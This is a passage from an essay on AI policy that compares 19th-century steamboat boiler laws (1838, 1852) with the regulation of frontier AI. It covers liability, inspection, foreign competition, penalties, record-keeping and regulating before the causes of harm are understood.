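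Outdated rules can also be too strict. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required a person with a red flag to walk ahead. Lindsey explains that Parliament was thinking of steam engines weighing up to fourteen tons. It did not raise the speed limit until 1896, by which time inventors had built much lighter motor cars.

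Rapid change therefore weakens inspection against fixed technical standards. It also weakens negligence, because courts have to decide what reasonable care required while good practice was changing. Strict liability has an advantage here because a court does not need to identify the right precaution.

### Attackers and rival governments

Steamboat engineers could be reckless, but they did not normally want their boilers to burst, and they worked close enough to be among the first killed. Bernhardt reports that some still tampered with safety equipment after 1852, for example by wiring down the Evans guards.

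A terrorist using an AI model may try thousands of ways to cause harm, a problem that boiler inspectors did not face. In the hydrostatic test, water pressed on every part of the boiler at once, so the test could expose a weak plate. An AI tester has to search for weak points, and an attacker who finds one the tester missed can share it with others.

Malicious use also weakens liability because the developer can blame the criminal, as in the hospital attack example. Inspectors can require safeguards without waiting for a court to decide who was responsible.

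Congress could require boiler tests without risking the loss of Mississippi trade to a foreign fleet, but lawmakers now worry that delaying AI at home will help developers in other countries. This weakens the political case for both liability and inspection, especially for slow reviews before release. The concern about foreign competition deserves attention. Lindsey cites commentators who blame Britain's 1865 act on early motor vehicles for letting France, Germany and the United States get ahead in cars, although the law was only one of many influences on the industry.

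Foreign competition also reduces the safety that a national law can provide. Suppose, as an invented example, that American developers create three-quarters of the world's catastrophic AI risk and a law halves the risk they create. Total risk falls by 37.5 percent, even if foreign developers carry on as before. That would still be a large benefit, so foreign competition is a reason to keep rules efficient and seek agreements abroad, rather than to have no rules.

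### Where AI is easier to regulate

There are far fewer frontier developers than there were steamboats. In their first three months under the 1852 act, inspectors at Louisville alone certified 72 vessels and licensed 176 pilots and 263 engineers and assistants, according to Bernhardt. An AI regulator could station a full team at every leading developer. Lindsey suggests learning from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors have offices at nuclear plants but report to independent regional administrators.

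Copying makes AI models harder to control, but it also makes testing more efficient. Inspectors had to test each boiler separately because each could have its own flaws and corrosion. Copies of the same model are identical, so one thorough test can provide evidence about millions of uses if the safeguards and tools are also the same. However, a dangerous flaw in one copy is also present in all the others.

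Having only a few developers also helps victims, who have fewer possible defendants to investigate. But it can give each developer more influence over its regulator. Lindsey notes that the largest meatpackers came to support federal inspection in 1906, partly to restore public confidence, once taxpayers rather than the companies were to pay for it. The rules also burdened smaller competitors more heavily. Independent experts are hard to find for both technologies. Judges who appointed steamboat inspectors under the 1838 act struggled to find people who understood boilers and had no financial interest in making them.

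Frontier developers can also pay far more than steamboat owners could. Langlois and colleagues found that corporations owned only 6.5 percent of western steamboats even in 1860. Many other owners had little besides the boat. The 1838 presumption of negligence may have had little effect partly because these owners couldn't pay large damages. Its weak record is therefore poor evidence against liability for AI accidents costing hundreds of millions or a few billion dollars, which the leading developers could pay.

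But lawmakers have to set penalties with that wealth in mind. Schwarcz and Wolff note that California's SB 53 limits financial penalties to $1 million. For a company with $5 billion in yearly revenue, that is 0.02 percent. The $500 penalty for running an unlicensed steamboat was much larger in proportion, at nearly 3 percent of the value of an average boat, though a boat's value and a company's revenue are different measures.

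Better records strengthen both liability and inspection. A boiler explosion often destroyed the evidence of its cause, but a developer that runs its own model can record requests, answers and the actions of its agents. Investigators could not repeat a steamboat explosion with the same boiler, but if the developer keeps the exact version of the model involved in an accident, they can repeat the request and test whether a proposed safeguard would have prevented the harm.

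This advantage depends on developers keeping the records and giving investigators access to them while protecting users' privacy. It largely disappears when people download a model and run it on their own computers, because the developer may never see what they do with it.

### Acting before anyone fully understood explosions

Congress regulated steamboat boilers while the causes of explosions were still disputed, so the comparison does not fail merely because AI researchers cannot yet fully explain how their models behave. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, lists disagreement about those causes among the obstacles Congress faced. The Franklin Institute had disproved some popular theories by 1836, but confusion continued through the debates over replacing the 1838 act.

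Bernhardt describes a practical way around the dispute. William Redfield, a steamboat company agent, wanted stronger boilers and qualified engineers, which would improve safety regardless of what caused explosions. Similarly, the hydrostatic test could expose a weak boiler even if the inspector was wrong about how steam behaved. The Evans safety guard, by contrast, depended on an alloy that chemists never made reliable.

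Frazier argues that lawmakers must identify a harm precisely before they intervene, and that the 1838 act failed because it targeted engineers instead of boilers. But the act required boiler inspections, though without a pressure test, and did not examine engineers. The more successful 1852 act covered boilers, water levels and engineers together, which was a reasonable response to uncertainty about the cause of explosions.

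Congress needed some reliable facts to regulate steamboats, such as the link between low water and boiler explosions, but not a complete theory. AI regulators have fewer measurements they can connect so directly to a catastrophe. They can still require precautions that limit harm from several causes, such as keeping dangerous tests off the internet and protecting model weights from theft.
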